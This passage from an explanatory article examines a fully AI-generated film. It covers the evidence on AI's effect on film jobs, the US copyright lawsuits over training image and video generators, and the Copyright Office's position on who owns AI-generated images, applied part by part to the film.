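Measuring AI's effect on film jobs requires employment figures that separate it from the other causes of Hollywood's slump, including the 2023 strikes, cuts at streaming services and the movement of productions abroad. Most of the published evidence consists of forecasts or opinion rather than counts of lost jobs. Duke University, for instance, predicts that disruption could reach screenwriters, technical crews and actors.

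In early 2024 the consultancy CVL Economics published a survey of 300 entertainment executives and managers. Three-quarters said generative AI had already helped their divisions cut or combine jobs. CVL estimated that the technology would disrupt about 204,000 US entertainment jobs within three years. The Animation Guild, which had an interest in the result, helped commission the study, and executives may have credited AI with cuts they would have made anyway. The three years are nearly over, so the forecast could now be checked against payroll data, although the data alone wouldn't show why each job disappeared.

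### Training on other people's work

Many artists object that the developers of image and video models copied their work without asking or paying. London's comments on labor and cost don't address this objection, because a crew can work 60 hours a week and still be using an unfairly built tool.

Developers usually reply that training is fair use, an exception in US law that allows some copying without permission. Courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the original, how much of it was copied, and the effect on the market for it. Developers say a model learns general patterns and produces something new. Artists respond that the new pictures compete with theirs.

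The lawsuits most relevant to London are those against Midjourney, which he used for *The Patchwright*. The table lists the main US cases as they stood at the end of 2025.

| Plaintiffs and defendants | Filed | Complaint | Status at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarah Andersen and other artists v. Stability AI, Midjourney, DeviantArt and Runway | January 2023 | Copying artists' work to build image generators | A judge let the main copyright claims proceed in August 2024; no trial yet |
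| Getty Images v. Stability AI | February 2023, refiled in California in August 2025 | Copying millions of photographs | Undecided |
| Jingna Zhang and other artists v. Google | April 2024 | Copying artists' work to train the image generator Imagen | Undecided |
| Disney and Universal v. Midjourney | June 2025 | Training on their films and generating their characters | Midjourney pleaded fair use; undecided |
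| Warner Bros. Discovery v. Midjourney | September 2025 | The same, with characters such as Superman | Undecided |
| Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery v. MiniMax | September 2025 | Training a video generator, Hailuo AI, and generating their characters | Undecided |

At that point, no US court had decided whether training an image or video generator is fair use. Any of these cases may have progressed since then.

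The closest rulings concerned text. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup held that Anthropic could train its models on books it had bought, but could not build a permanent library of pirated copies. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case. Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in a similar case because the writers who sued had offered too little evidence of harm to the market for their books. He thought training without permission would be illegal in many cases, since a model can flood a market with competing work.

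Chhabria's reasoning could help illustrators more than novelists, because a customer who needs one picture for a book cover can easily accept a generated one instead. The US Copyright Office took a similar view in a draft report in May 2025. It said some commercial training goes beyond the established limits of fair use, particularly when the output competes with the originals and the developer got them illegally.

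The studios' cases object both to what AI models produce and to how they were trained, and London's film is less exposed to the first complaint. Disney and Universal showed that Midjourney would produce recognizable versions of characters such as Darth Vader. London's team invented its own characters, alphabet and city, and nobody has publicly identified a shot in the film that copies a particular work. The complaint about training would still apply to any model the crew used that was trained on unlicensed work, however original the film is.

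A victory for the artists probably wouldn't remove the film from theaters, because they are suing the companies that built the models, mainly for money and for orders restricting those companies' conduct. But a large judgment could make the tools more expensive or force a company to withdraw one, which would affect London's next film.

The factual part of the objection is easier to settle than the legal part. David Holz, Midjourney's founder, told Forbes in 2022 that the company had not sought consent from living artists. Kuaishou has disclosed much less about its video model, Kling. How far the objection applies to the film depends on which software was used and what each model was trained on, and no full list of either is public. Settling the legal part will require a final court judgment about an image or video model, probably after appeals.

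Even that wouldn't satisfy everyone, because a court could allow a practice that the actors' union still considers unfair. Training models on licensed material is one possible compromise. Asteria works with Moonvalley, a company that says it trained its Marey video model only on licensed footage. London could answer the complaint more directly by using such a model, though for the short film he preferred Kling to all its rivals.

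### Who owns a generated image

Fable may be unable to stop others from copying individual shots of its film, because US copyright protects only work by human authors. In January 2025, the Copyright Office explained how it applies that principle to generative AI in Part 2 of its report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*.

The Office concluded that, with the technology then generally available, prompts alone don't give users enough control over the result to make them its authors. One of its examples was a prompt for a cat in a robe, reading a newspaper and smoking a pipe. The prompt left the cat's breed, coloring and pose to the software, which also added an unrequested human hand. In the Office's view, running a prompt again gives the user more pictures to choose from but no more control over them.

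Using AI doesn't remove the copyright in what people contribute, however. Copyright can cover human work that remains visible in the output, a person's creative changes to it, and a creative selection or arrangement of generated material. The Office decides each case on its facts. It said, for example, that a film with AI-generated effects or backgrounds can be protected as a whole even if the effects and backgrounds aren't protected separately.

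London's film stretches that example, because AI generated every image in it. Assuming the crew worked much as it did on *The Patchwright*, the Office's position would probably apply as follows:

| Part of the film | Human contribution | Likely copyright |
|---|---|---|
| Script | London and Jacob Batchelor wrote it | Yes |
| Recorded voices and music | Actors and musicians performed them | Yes, in the recordings |
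| Edit | Razvan Ilinca and the crew chose and ordered the shots | Yes, in the selection and arrangement |
| First frame of a shot | The crew designed, combined and reworked images | Possibly, for human work that remains visible |
| Movement within a shot | The crew wrote a prompt and chose a version | Probably not |

The first frame is the hardest part to classify. A person who paints a coat onto a generated figure has a reasonable claim to the coat if it is still visible in the finished picture. London's team also painted arrows on images to show Nano Banana what to change. The arrows took work and guided the result, but they would count for much less because they don't appear in it.

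Combining several generated elements in one picture may be enough for copyright registration. In January 2025 the Copyright Office registered *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, an image made by repeatedly selecting and replacing areas of a generated picture. The registration covers the maker's selection and arrangement, and London could make a similar claim for a still that combines a character, a butcher and a market. The claim would be harder to extend to the four seconds of video that follow, because a model determines how the man walks.

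A pirate who uploaded the whole film would therefore infringe several copyrights, including the script's. Someone who used one silent shot of a city in an advertisement might not infringe any. Using a shot of Grimes's character would be riskier, because Grimes could object to the commercial use of her likeness even if nobody owned the copyright in the image.

Protecting the characters by copyright may be the biggest commercial problem. Studios earn money from sequels and toys because other companies can't freely copy their characters. The copyright in London's script could cover a character described there in enough detail, but a manufacturer might be free to copy a generated design that appears only in the images. A studio considering buying the rights to London's fictional world would want to know which designs he drew and which came from Midjourney.

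The makers' best reply is that they did far more than type prompts. Edward Saatchi's argument that AI was only a creative tool has a better chance on copyright than it had with the Academy, because copyright doesn't depend on who created the movement. Design, editing and sound all count toward copyright in the film as a whole, but they don't give Fable the rights to every shot.

A court could reject the Office's view of prompts. The artist Jason Allen has asked a federal court in Colorado to overturn the Office's refusal to register *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, a Midjourney image that he says took at least 624 prompts. The court had not ruled by the end of 2025. If Allen wins, London would have a stronger claim to any individual shots that London's crew guided just as closely.

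The best evidence for this film would be a copyright registration and the production files. The Copyright Office requires applicants to disclose substantial AI-generated material and exclude it from their claim, so a registration would show what Fable thinks it owns, but none has been reported. The files could show what people drew, changed or combined in each shot. Fable presumably still has many of them but hasn't published them.
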